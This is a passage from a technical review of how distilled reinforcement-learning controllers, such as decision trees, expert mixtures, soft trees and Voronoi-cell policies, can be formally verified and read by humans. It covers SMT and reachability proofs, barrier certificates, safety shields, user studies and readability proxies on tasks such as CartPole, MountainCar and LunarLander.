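A critic could say that SkillTree is as opaque as the policy it replaces. The tree might choose skill 5 because of the kettle's position, but it doesn't show how the arm will move. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the neural network at the low level limits transparency. The skills also have no names, because the training method discovers them from recordings.

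The hierarchy makes the opaque part of the controller easier to test because it divides that part into separate skills, which a single large network doesn't have. Wen and colleagues ran each of the 16 kitchen skills on its own and measured how often it completed each subtask, which showed what the skill was for. An engineer can also look up which skill was active when something went wrong, then retrain that skill or change the tree to stop using it.

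In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a review of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write that people can follow and correct a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" much more easily than a list of joint forces. They also warn that abstraction can hide important details. A fixed skill for opening doors may fail on a door that sticks, and a skill-level description would not reveal this in advance.

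Testing each skill separately helps find faults but doesn't verify the whole policy, because the tree's next choice depends on where the last skill's network left the arm. To verify the whole policy, an engineer would need a guarantee for each skill, for example that if the arm starts within a given region, it finishes within another and never hits the kettle on the way. The conditions at the tree's nodes could then link these guarantees together. Proving each guarantee still means verifying a network, which was the original problem, but over a shorter period and a smaller set of states.

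If an engineer can prove that every option in HIPO is safe from every state, the policy is safe whichever options the high-level network selects. Poor choices could still lower the return, but they couldn't cause an accident. The same argument works for any hierarchy with safe parts, and it is easier to apply when those parts are short programs than when they are networks.

### Programs from language models

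Language models can write policies in general-purpose languages, which removes the need for a narrow sketch. Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The task was to find a goal in a maze with few walls, where following the nearest wall doesn't work. They scored each program by its return and used no neural teacher.

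After 21 rounds, the system produced a Python program for breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores a map in order of distance from the start. The program scored 1.00 on both the 20 by 20 training mazes and 100 by 100 mazes. A network with memory, trained with PPO, averaged 0.09 on the smaller mazes and 0.11 on the larger ones. The language model was Qwen 2.5-Coder, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

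Breadth-first search keeps a queue of places to visit, and the queue grows with the maze. A tree or a state machine with a fixed number of modes can't store such a list, so the program clearly does something that the other models in this field cannot. But the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells as it works through the queue, which a real robot can't do. The result comes from a single run, and the model had almost certainly seen breadth-first search many times in its training data.

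A foundation model can replace the neural controller as the teacher, so that the student learns the model's prior knowledge. *InnateCoder* uses a foundation model to write programs that serve as options in Karel and in MicroRTS, a small strategy game. The model has probably learned that a player should gather resources and build structures before training an army, but it is too slow to control dozens of units in real time. The programs apply that knowledge at the speed of the game, so the model does not have to play the game itself.

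## What each model costs the verifier

Verifying a controller can mean two different things. The nudging test that Bastani and colleagues ran on Pong measures how far a state can move before the action changes, so it involves only the controller. Closed-loop verification is harder, because it proves something about what happens when the controller runs the system. The verifier needs four things:

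- the policy π, written as constraints
- the dynamics f, which give the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))
- the horizon T, which is the number of steps the proof covers
- the starting states and the property. A safety property requires every state on the path to be safe, and a reachability property requires the path to reach a goal by step T.

To prove a safety property, an engineer uses an SMT solver to look for a counterexample, a starting state whose path becomes unsafe within T steps. If the solver proves that none exists, the controller is safe for T steps from every starting state. Simulation can also find counterexamples, but it can't prove that there are none, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

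*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes two ways to set up the proof. The first encodes the whole horizon in a single formula, with a copy of the policy for each of the T steps. The second computes the set of reachable states a few steps at a time, so each formula is much smaller, but it usually overestimates the set, and the errors build up. A proof of safety is still valid, because the enlarged set contains every state that is actually reachable. However, an unsafe state in the enlarged set may be a false alarm.

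### How an ordinary tree cuts up a set of states

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies single axis-aligned trees by the second method. It starts with a box, a range for each state variable. The tree's tests split the box into smaller boxes with one action each, and the dynamics map each smaller box forward to the next step.

A box can represent the cuts exactly, because the tests run parallel to its sides, but it usually overestimates the movement. Suppose x and v both range from 0 to 1, and the next state is x′ = x + v and v′ = v − x. The square becomes a tilted square with an area of 2, but the smallest box around it has an area of 4. If the verifier draws a new box after each of ten such steps, the last box has 1,024 times the area of the true set. A zonotope, a symmetric shape whose sides can tilt, represents the tilted square exactly. But cutting a zonotope with an axis-aligned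 test usually leaves pieces that aren't zonotopes, so the verifier has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues use boxes for CartPole and zonotopes for MountainCar.

On CartPole, the verifier proved the trees safe for an average of 63.8 steps. Starting half of the new training episodes from states ten steps before a violation raised the average to at least 92.7 steps, and some runs stopped only because the verifier ran out of memory. On MountainCar with a continuous force, 53 of 60 runs turned an unsafe tree into one that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position.

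A high return was a poor indicator of safety. None of the CartPole trees with nearly the maximum return passed verification for all 200 steps, and the verifier could confirm that one of them was safe for only 27 steps. Some of the violations may be false alarms, but an engineer can't tell whether they are from the return alone.

Some trees will take a lot of computation to verify by any method. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that verifying the safety of a decision-tree policy is PSPACE-complete for a fixed horizon, so there is no known efficient algorithm for it. Without a time limit the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Both results hold even for the simplest dynamics, where the action alone determines how the state changes.

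### Hard mixtures and the CartPole proof

A solver can ignore the softmax in a hard gate. All the weights share a denominator and the exponential function always increases, so the largest weight belongs to the largest linear score. Expert i therefore acts exactly when

(θᵢ − θⱼ)·s ≥ 0 for every other expert j,

apart from ties. The solver combines these inequalities with the ordinary tests on the path through that expert's tree.

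Vasic and colleagues used this encoding to verify MoËT_h policies on CartPole with Z3. They checked that the pole stays within a fixed angle of upright for ten steps, a property taken from Bastani and colleagues' work on single trees. Every policy passed. Verification took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight.

Ten steps are only a fifth of a second of simulated time, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The proof also uses a linear approximation of the dynamics, so it doesn't strictly apply to the simulated cart. Bastani and colleagues suggest improving the proof by bounding the true dynamics above and below with piecewise linear functions, and by looking for a set of states that the controller never leaves.

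Eight experts with four leaves each give 32 possible cases per step, so a verifier could have to check 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations over ten steps. At a million per second, this would take about 36 years.

Solvers avoid this by ruling out many combinations at once. Z3 assumes that some of the inequalities hold and checks whether they are compatible. If they aren't, it finds a small group that causes the contradiction and never tries that group again. For example, if expert 3 cannot act at the first step from any starting state, Z3 can rule out an eighth of all combinations, about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. In CartPole, the pole always starts close to upright, so the system cannot reach many regions in the first few steps.

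Verification time depended more on the number of experts than on the depth of their trees, probably because a test inside a tree limits one variable, while a comparison between experts involves all four. Two experts require one such comparison at each step, and eight require 28. The CartPole mixture with the highest return had two constant experts, so it was also one of the fastest to verify.

A single tree with 32 leaves also has 32 cases per step, so this count doesn't show how oblique boundaries make verification harder. They do so when the verifier propagates boxes. If a diagonal test cuts a square from corner to corner, the smallest box around each triangle is the original square, so the verifier has to consider both actions in every state of the square. Polyhedra can represent the cut exactly because their flat sides can lie at any angle, but computing with them gets slower as the number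 of sides grows. A mixture that is easy to verify for ten steps with an SMT solver could therefore be hard to verify with the box method used to verify trees for 90 steps.

### Soft trees require bounds

An SMT solver's exact methods for linear arithmetic cover weighted sums and comparisons, but not a soft tree's sigmoids or the products of those sigmoids along each path.

A soft tree of depth 1 is an exception when the actions are discrete. With two actions, the blended probability of "push right" rises or falls steadily with the single weighted sum, so it crosses one half at only one value, and the policy is a linear inequality however gradual the test is. At depth 2, the probability includes products such as σ(αz₀)σ(αz₂), and the boundary between actions is generally curved.

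A verifier can still calculate bounds. If a test's weighted sum lies between l and u throughout a small region, the probability of going right lies between σ(αl) and σ(αu). The verifier can then multiply these ranges along each path and add up the weighted leaf outputs. The resulting bounds are sound but can be very loose. Suppose a test goes right with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and both leaves output a command of 1. The controller always outputs 1, but adding the two ranges gives 0.8 to 1.2, because the calculation doesn't require the two probabilities to add up to one.

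Taylor models reduce this error by representing the output as a polynomial in the state plus a small range for the remainder. The two probabilities then share polynomial terms, which cancel when they should. Tools that analyse networks with sigmoid units could also handle the tests in a soft tree, but they would need to bound the products of gates too.

There doesn't seem to be a published closed-loop proof for a distilled soft tree of the kind that Frosst and Hinton introduced. The nearest result comes from Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*. Their controllers are short programs trained on reward, with linear formulas in the branches. They interpret "if B then C else E" as

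σ(B) × C + (1 − σ(B)) × E,

so each program is in effect a small soft tree with linear leaves. They verify these programs with Flow*, a reachability tool based on Taylor models. The table compares the time this took with the time that two other tools needed to verify neural controllers for the same tasks.

| Task | Program, Flow* | Network, ReachNN* | Network, Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.95 s | 57 s | No proof |
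| CartPole | 8.97 s | No proof | No proof |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5.56 s | No proof | 1,512 s |
| Quadrotor | 2.21 s | Not applicable | 697 s |
| Cart on a spring (Tora) | 3.71 s | No proof | 83 s |
| MountainCar | 233.45 s | Not applicable | 52 s |

The networks are small, with two or three hidden layers of 16 to 64 units. On MountainCar, the network was quicker to verify. Wang and Zhu attribute this to the task's switching dynamics, which their tool does not yet handle efficiently. The table compares different controllers as well as different tools, so it can't show how much of the time saved is due to the program's structure.

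Softness even helps here, because neighbouring states get similar commands and the verifier can carry a single set from one step to the next instead of splitting it at every border. But these programs have only a few tests. A full soft tree of depth 5 has 31 tests and multiplies five sigmoids for each of its 32 leaves, and it is hard to tell from the published timings whether the method would work at that size.

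The proof also applies only to the soft program. Wang and Zhu's first program for an oscillator task has the condition 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0. At the origin, in the middle of the target region, the first branch gives a command of 0.35 and the second gives 8.71. The sigmoid gives the first branch 98.5 per cent of the weight, so the program outputs 0.48. A hardened version would output 0.35 and need its own proof.

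### What happens at the borders of regions

Within one region, a linear controller is very easy to analyse. If the system itself is linear, with sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ, substituting the formula aₜ = Wᵢsₜ + bᵢ gives

sₜ₊₁ = (A + BWᵢ)sₜ + Bbᵢ.

The controlled system is therefore piecewise affine, meaning it follows one linear formula plus a constant in each region. The difficulties come from switching between regions.

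A policy that switches between controllers can fail even when each controller works on its own, so proving each one separately is not enough. Suppose one controller moves the state (x, y) to (2y, 0) and another moves it to (0, 2x). Either one alone brings every state to (0, 0) in two steps. But if a policy uses the first controller when y is further from zero than x is, and the second otherwise, a state that starts at (0, 1) moves to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps growing. Four Voronoi codewords produce these regions, with (0, 1) and (0, −1) assigned to the first controller and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the second.

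The command can also jump at a border. In the three-region MountainCar policy, a car at rest just to the left of x = −0.37 gets a force of −0.88, while one just to the right gets +1. If the set of states lies across that border, the verifier has to split the set and follow both parts.

Chattering occurs when the controllers on both sides of the border push the state towards it, so the state crosses back and forth at almost every step. The hard controller that cycled between 0.1 and −0.4 chatters in this way. Each crossing can double the number of sets the verifier has to track, so 25 crossings could produce more than 33 million sets. A controller that could switch instantly might even switch infinitely often in a finite time.

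Schilling and colleagues avoid infinite switching by modelling a digital controller, which reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action until the next reading. The system can leave the safe region between two readings and return before the second, and a proof covering only the reading times would not rule this out. Their method therefore uses Taylor models to enclose every state the system can reach between readings, then splits the set of states at the next reading along the tree's decision boundaries.

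They applied it to trees distilled from neural controllers. The times are averages over ten runs.

| System | Tree nodes | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 15 s |
| Acrobot, smaller tree | 7 | 101 s |
| Acrobot, larger tree | 9 | 113 s |
| MountainCar (discrete time) | 9 | 7 s |

The paper also gives longer times for some of these systems, including 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor, so the times in the table are best read as rough magnitudes. Even so, tree size clearly does not determine verification time, since the seven-node Acrobot tree took longer than the 177-node quadrotor tree in the table. Acrobot's complicated dynamics require high precision, and Schilling and colleagues report that verification time depends mainly on how often a set of reachable states crosses a border between leaves. The set does not need to be split if the neighbouring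 leaves have the same action.

The cart-pole proof has no time limit. After some steps, the analysis reached only states it had already covered, so the tree keeps the pole balanced forever from the chosen starting states. This is much stronger than a proof for ten steps, although the tree and starting states differed from those in the MoËT_h test. Verification failed for a controller that first has to swing the pole up from a hanging position.

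Schilling and colleagues' trees have constant leaves. In regional linear controllers, the command varies within each region. Taylor models can represent that variation, but most of these controllers also have oblique borders. The Voronoi students for BipedalWalker have about 117 cells, so a verifier might have to consider 6,786 pairwise comparisons between cells at each step. The robot's feet hitting the ground adds more switches. Deproost and colleagues' students don't appear to have a published closed-loop proof.

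### Invariants remove the time limit

The number of cases grows with the horizon because the verifier follows the system step by step. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by looking for an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. It contains every starting state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
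3. From any state in the set, the program's action leads to another state in the set.

The system can then never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs. Checking the third condition involves only one step.

To find such a set, a solver searches for a polynomial E(s), called a barrier certificate, that is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next. Suppose a controller halves x at each step, starts with x between −1 and 1, and must keep x between −2 and 2. Then E = x² − 1 works because it is at most zero at every starting state and positive outside the limits, and each step changes it by ¼x² − x² = −¾x², which is never positive.

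Zhu and colleagues distil a neural controller for an inverted pendulum into the program

−12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity.

The pendulum's initial angle (in degrees) and angular velocity (in degrees per second) are between −20 and 20, and both must stay between −90 and 90. The search looks for a program that acts like the network, with a large penalty for any unsafe state, and the solver then tries to find a barrier certificate for that program. If no certificate exists, the search uses the counterexample to look for another program. The equations of motion are polynomial approximations, so the proof depends on their accuracy.

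Invariants also suit a policy made of several programs. Suppose program 1's invariant covers only some of the starting states and program 2's covers the rest. A policy that uses program 1 inside its invariant and program 2 elsewhere is safe, because neither program can take the system outside both invariants. Each program has its own proof, and switching at the borders is safe because the invariants define them. In ordinary regional controllers, the borders come from fitting the teacher, so a controller can easily send the state out of its own region.

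### Training a program until its proof succeeds

Wang and Zhu instead verify the whole program at once, over a fixed number of steps. A correct program can fail this check if the verifier overestimates the set of reachable states. Their first oscillator program succeeded in extensive simulations, but Flow*'s estimate of the reachable states grew too large to fit inside the target. They therefore use the failed proof to adjust the program.

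1. Flow* encloses the reachable states during each control step.
2. The algorithm measures the worst violation anywhere in these enclosures, including how far the last one extends outside the target. A value of zero means that the proof has succeeded.
3. It changes the program's parameters slightly in random directions, repeats the analysis each time, and estimates which changes reduce the violation.
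4. It updates the parameters and starts again.

The violation includes the error in the estimate, so training favours programs that are easy to analyse as well as safe. It also covers the time between control steps, which ordinary reinforcement learning never samples.

The method found a verified program for each of the 14 tasks, and half of the original programs passed at the first attempt. On the oscillator task, the whole procedure took 26 seconds, including 1.7 seconds for the final proof. Each proof has to be fast because every round involves several. ReachNN* spent more than 13,000 seconds on a single neural controller for the cart on a spring without producing a usable result, and Wang and Zhu conclude that a loop like theirs would be infeasible in that case.

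### Ensembles and groups of small networks

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a set of gradient-boosted trees, has no gate. Every tree gives each action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. All the trees affect every decision, as in a soft mixture, but the policy adds constants instead of multiplying sigmoids. The arithmetic is simple, but the number of possible leaf combinations grows with each added tree, and 20 trees of 16 leaves each have up to 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴.

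*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) uses Veritas, a tool built for tree ensembles. Veritas starts with a box of inputs and narrows it until it overlaps only one leaf in each tree. To verify a policy over time, the method groups the states by a list of yes/no conditions and uses Veritas to check whether the policy can move the system from one group to another. If no chain of moves leads from the starting groups to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. If a chain exists only because the groups are too coarse, the method adds conditions and tries again.

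Veritas accepts only limits on single variables, but the dynamics include equations that relate variables, such as y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues encode each equation as extra trees that subtract a large number from the action's score whenever the variables violate it. For whole-number variables, this requires one tree for every combination of values that violates the equation, so it is practical only when each equation has few variables.

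Veritas was at least ten times faster than the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest tasks. The ensembles were also nearly always faster to verify than their neural teachers. Several proofs for the ensembles succeeded, some within seconds, where the same check on the teacher reached the 12-hour limit. On most of the planning tasks, the ensembles still chose the teacher's action almost every time. All the tasks have discrete actions, and most, such as moving blocks or storing aircraft parts, have whole-number states, so the results provide little evidence about robots with continuous commands.

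*MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) keeps neural networks as students but makes them very small. The method adds a narrow layer just before the teacher network's output, then trains a separate network of at most 16 hidden units to reproduce each unit in that layer. Linear formulas turn the small networks' outputs into actions. These students kept most of the teacher's return, even on running robots, with about a ninth as many parameters on average.

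To verify a MountainCar student, Dey and colleagues divide the state space into 252 rectangles. The tool Sherlock bounds each small network's output over each rectangle, and the linear formulas then show which actions are possible there. Most rectangles allow only one action, and an engineer can divide the others further.

This checks the controller's outputs but not the closed loop, because it doesn't follow where the car goes next. An engineer could extend the check by using the dynamics to work out which rectangles each action can lead to. But a grid is practical only for a few variables. With ten intervals for each of BipedalWalker's 24 variables, the grid would have 10²⁴ cells.

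Analysing the networks separately also loses information. If two networks' outputs vary between 0 and 1 but always match, their difference is always zero, yet separate bounds would put it anywhere between −1 and 1. A joint analysis avoids this error, but four networks of 16 units each have up to 2⁶⁴ combined patterns of active units.

### Several drones at once

Using multiple controllers also increases the verifier's work, because it has to consider combinations of their states. Farooq and Iqbal translated their drones' trees into a model for PRISM, a tool that calculates the probability of events in systems with random behaviour. They avoided modelling the whole team by checking each pair of drones separately and adding up the collision probabilities. If each pair's figure is correct, the sum can't be lower than the true probability of at least one collision.

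Verification took 52 minutes for five drones, which form ten pairs, and 3 hours and 46 minutes for seven. The five-drone team met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. It missed the target for capturing everything within 200 steps (43.8 per cent against a required 50) and one target for dividing up roles.

These results are weaker than the other proofs in this section because the probability for each pair is an estimate. A pair's behaviour depends on nearby drones, which the model represents with random movements based on 1,000 recorded episodes. The model also randomises each tree's fixed choice to imitate the disagreement between tree and network. In an average leaf, it takes the tree's action 94 per cent of the time. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that their guarantees are not conservative. They estimate that using a range for each probability would raise the collision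 figure from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent, still below the 1 per cent limit, and take two or three times as long.

### A proof about the student does not cover the teacher

Every proof in this section applies only to the controller that the verifier analysed. If an engineer verifies the student but deploys the neural teacher, the proof does not apply.

A proof that a distilled student is safe does not show that its neural teacher is safe. In one of Jain and colleagues' tasks, a small wheeled robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. One of the neural teachers can drive forwards when it is directly in front of a wall, and so can hit it. Both kinds of ensemble distilled from that teacher turn instead, and the verifier proved them safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged the students to behave differently from the teacher.

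High fidelity isn't enough to extend a safety proof from the distilled model to the network. For Farooq and Iqbal's drones, agreement was 97.9 per cent, but the worst-case bound was still useless.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* converts a neural controller into an exact tree, one that makes the same decisions, so a proof about one also holds for the other. But an exact tree has to reproduce every distinction that affects the network's action, including needless ones that a simpler student would leave out.

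Zhu and colleagues keep using the teacher without proving anything about it, by making their verified program a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the program's invariant, the shield lets the network act. Otherwise, the program takes over with an action that keeps the system inside. The shield typically slows the controller by no more than a few per cent, and it never had to intervene in the pendulum simulations. The combined controller can achieve nearly the network's full return, and the proof covers its safety as long as the model that predicts the next state is accurate.

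## What a human reader gives up

A proof covers only the properties that an engineer thought to write down. Reading the policy can reveal other problems, such as a rule that makes no physical sense or a sensor that the controller ignores. But researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what a reader should be able to do with it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates several meanings of the word, and three of them matter when choosing a student:

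- **Simulating one decision.** A person can take a state and work out the action by hand in a reasonable time.
- **Understanding the whole policy.** A person can read all of it and keep it in mind.
- **Understanding one part in isolation.** Each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

Lipton argues that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A very deep tree, or a linear formula with hundreds of variables, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

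### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

The table compares how much work a reader would need to do to understand several students for LunarLander, which has eight state variables. The soft tree is hypothetical, and the sizes of the other students come from the experiments described earlier.

| Student | To work out one action | To read the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree, depth 6 | 6 comparisons | Up to 63 tests and 64 actions |
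| Oblique tree, depth 2 | 16 multiplications | 31 numbers |
| Mixture of seven constants | 56 multiplications | 63 numbers and 7 actions |
| Soft tree, depth 5 | 248 multiplications and 31 sigmoids | 279 numbers and 32 leaves |
| 56 Voronoi cells | 448 squared differences and 16 multiplications | About 1,450 numbers |

An axis-aligned tree is by far the easiest to follow for one decision, because the reader can ignore every branch except one. An oblique tree takes more arithmetic per decision, but the whole policy is much shorter. A soft tree has no single path to follow, and its parts are hard to understand in isolation because the effect of each test depends on the other tests and the leaves.

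A large model can still have readable parts, as Gjærum and colleagues argue for trees with linear leaves. If the inputs are meaningful and each test uses one variable, a person can understand every test and formula however large the tree grows, but can simulate the tree only if it isn't too deep. In their ship-docking tree, an engineer could check the formulas behind one set of commands, but could not keep all 681 leaves in mind.

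### Oblique tests mix units

Hu and colleagues give an example of a very short policy with an oblique test. Their program for CartPole pushes left if

−0.16 − 0.31 × cart position − 2.1 × cart velocity − 6.6 × pole angle − 2.3 × pole angular velocity > 0,

and otherwise pushes right. It reaches the maximum return of 500. Anyone with a calculator can simulate it, and the general idea is clear: push towards the side where the pole is leaning or falling.

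The individual weights are harder to interpret, because the sum adds metres to radians. The pole angle has the largest weight, 6.6 per radian. Measuring the angle in degrees would make this weight 0.12, the smallest of the four, without changing the controller's behaviour.

A reader also can't tell from the weights what the task requires. This program gives the angle almost three times the weight of the angular velocity, but the two-expert MoËT policy for CartPole gives the angular velocity the larger weight (25.33 against 20.64) and also earned the maximum return. An axis-aligned test such as "is the angle above 0.05?" avoids mixing units.

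### Borders that are hard to describe

Within a Voronoi cell, the reader has a single linear formula, but it is hard to tell where the cell ends, because its borders depend on the positions of all the neighbouring codewords. Deproost and colleagues concede in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* that these borders may be too complex to give any insight, and leave describing them to future work.

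They try to survey the larger policies by plotting the codewords on two variables at a time. For LunarLander, the codewords cluster near the height where the craft starts its descent and near the ground, which suggests that the teacher's behaviour is more complicated there. For BipedalWalker, they cluster at horizontal speeds of about 0.2 and 0.7, but this is hard to explain because 22 other variables could be responsible. Codewords that are close on such a plot may also be far apart in the full state space.

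### Eight experts for a robot arm

The Reacher policy in *SMOSE* has only eight linear experts, and its researchers explain them one by one. The policy sets the torque on each of the arm's two joints to bring the fingertip to a target. The explanations use the target's coordinates, x and y, and the differences Δx and Δy, which are the fingertip's coordinates minus the target's. At each step, the expert with the highest score acts. These are three of the eight, with the smaller weights left out:

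| Expert | Score | Torque on joint 1 | Torque on joint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9y − 5.8Δy | 2.9y + 4.8Δx | −3.6x + 2.4Δx + 5.0Δy |
| 4 | 4.1y + 2.1Δx − 6.0Δy | −3.9x | 2.9Δy |
| 8 | −2.6y + 10.3Δy | 3.6x − 2.2Δx | 4.4Δy |

Suppose the target is at (0.1, 0.1) and the fingertip is at (0.1, 0). Expert 4 has the highest score, 1.01, followed by Expert 3 with 0.97, so Expert 4 sets the torques to −0.39 and −0.29. If the fingertip were at (0.05, 0) instead, Expert 4's score would fall to 0.91, and Expert 3 would take over with torques of 0.05 and −0.98. A reader can evaluate the formulas in a minute, but they don't make it obvious why such a small change in position leads to such different commands.

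According to the researchers, Expert 4 tends to move the fingertip away from the target, and so do most of the terms in Expert 3. They suggest that Expert 3 builds up momentum that other experts then use to reach the target. If so, a reader who studied Expert 3 alone might mistake this behavior for a fault. To judge whether Expert 3 is useful, the reader has to follow the arm through several steps and switches between experts.

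Even the claim that an expert pushes away from the target is uncertain, because the direction in which a joint torque moves the fingertip depends on the arm's pose. Turning the second joint anticlockwise raises the fingertip when the forearm points right and lowers it when the forearm points left. The simplified formulas contain no joint angles, so a reader can't tell from the sign of a weight which way the fingertip will move.

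### Small trees that explain the router

To make the choice of expert easier to read, SMoSE also distils the router into eight decision trees of depth 3. It records which expert the router chooses in states stored during training, then trains one tree per expert to predict whether the router will choose that expert. The original router still controls the arm, so the trees affect only the explanation.

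The router always chooses exactly one expert, but each tree's output is independent of the others, so in some states several trees or none could output yes. The trees also replace oblique borders with at most three tests on any path, so they are likely to be least accurate near the borders, where a reader most needs help.

Rare experts are a particular problem because training gives "yes" and "no" examples equal total weight. Suppose an expert acts in 20 of 1,000 states, and its tree is right in 90 per cent of the states where the expert acts and 90 per cent of those where it doesn't. The tree correctly predicts "yes" in 18 states but also predicts "yes" in 98 states where another expert acts, so only 16 per cent of its "yes" predictions are correct.

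*SMOSE* warns against trusting simplified explanations of black-box policies in high-stakes settings. Its trees are less risky because a reader can check them against the router's published weights. But an engineer who relied on the trees could still blame the wrong expert for a failure, and replacing the router with them would create a new policy to verify.

### A study with 15 readers

Silva and colleagues tested whether people can simulate a policy. They gave 15 participants three CartPole policies: a hardened decision tree, a decision list (a tree in which each "yes" leads directly to an action) and a neural network. Participants predicted each policy's action in five states, then rated how understandable and usable the policy was. The researchers also timed them.

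Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with both. The network had been simplified to use binary weights and no nonlinear functions. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up.

This is good evidence that people find a small tree easier to simulate than a network, even with so few participants. But the study's hypotheses concerned ratings and speed, not how accurately people predicted the actions. It didn't ask participants to describe the whole policy or find a fault in it, and it didn't include the original soft tree, a mixture or a regional controller.

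Hardening barely changed the return of the CartPole tree that participants saw, but it cut the LunarLander tree's return from 98 to −88, so a readable tree may perform too poorly to deploy.

A larger survey tested formulas instead of policies. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses, each with eight questions. Half of the questions asked people to predict a formula's output or graph. The others asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it can become negative. The team then fitted a score that combines correct answers with people's confidence:

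79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × nonlinear operations − 4.5 × nested nonlinear operations.

Adding another weighted variable to a linear formula lowers this score by 1.8 points. Putting the formula inside a cosine lowers it by 4.1, and nesting that cosine inside another function lowers it considerably more. This suggests that a linear test with several variables may be easier to understand than a shorter formula such as the pendulum program, with its nested cosine, exponential and sign. The score is rough, with an average error of 26 per cent, and the survey used random formulas with no physical meaning.

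Hu and colleagues leave human evaluation of their programs to future work. They also warn that people may trust a policy too much because its code is readable, even if nobody has validated its behaviour.

### Proxies for readability

User studies are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured readability without human readers in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled neural teachers into about 40,000 students of four types: linear policies, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. They then rewrote the students as plain Python, with every operation written out. For example, a linear policy for MountainCar becomes three weighted sums and two comparisons.

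The time a program takes to choose an action is a proxy for how hard it is to simulate one decision, and its size in bytes is a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy. Writing out the operations matters because a call to a software library hides them. Without this step, students of the same type had almost the same measurements, whatever their size.

The ranking of model types depends on both the measure and the task. Trees are quicker to run than networks, but a network can be a shorter program than a tree with a similar number of parameters. By either measure, the best combination of return and readability came from a small network on LunarLander and from a tree on Pong. None of the students solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

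These results are a good reason not to treat any one model type as the most readable, but the proxies are imperfect substitutes for human readers. A computer can multiply two decimals almost as quickly as it can compare them, while a person can't, so running time probably makes linear formulas and networks look easier to read than they are. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than models that involve equations. They didn't measure mixtures or soft trees, though they expect their method to work for combinations of trees, linear policies and networks.

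### Pruning a single tree

Before accepting a richer model, an engineer can try to make the single tree smaller. Ringer and Tokic begin with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compare several ways to prune them. Their most successful method works as follows:

1. It runs the policy and counts how often the controller visits each node.
2. It removes a batch of the least-visited nodes and merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action.
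3. It runs the smaller tree and keeps the change only if the return stays above a threshold. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.
4. It repeats these steps until it can't remove anything else.

On CartPole, this reduced the tree to six leaves without lowering its performance. On LunarLander with continuous engines, the return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank.

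| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 |
| 654 | 219 |
| 126 | 164 |
| 116 | 138 |
| 32 | 206 |
| 29 | 185 |

The 32-leaf tree keeps 87 per cent of the original tree's return with 3 per cent of its leaves. Returns vary widely between episodes, with standard deviations from about 90 to 165, so part of the dip in the middle may be chance. A fair test of a richer student should still compare it with a pruned tree, because comparing it with a large unpruned tree can exaggerate how readable the student is.

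Pruning by visit count creates a safety risk because it may remove a rarely visited branch that handles an emergency. Checking the return protects that branch only if the emergency happens during the test episodes, so an engineer should verify the tree again after pruning.

Ringer and Tokic measure readability only by the number of leaves. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear variables might be easier to understand than a smaller one, and they recommend user studies to find out which measures reflect human understanding.

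### When a larger student is a worse copy

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a PPO teacher into a single tree and a random forest of 100 trees, and found that the single tree copied the teacher more accurately, even though the forest is harder to read. The teacher controls a simulated power grid with 14 substations by choosing among 219 ways to change its connections.

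| | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Total nodes | 199 | 190,628 |
| Agreement with the teacher's preferred action | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Student's action is among the teacher's top three | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Mean return (teacher: 4,530) | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Episodes completed out of 100 (teacher: 37) | 59 | 59 |

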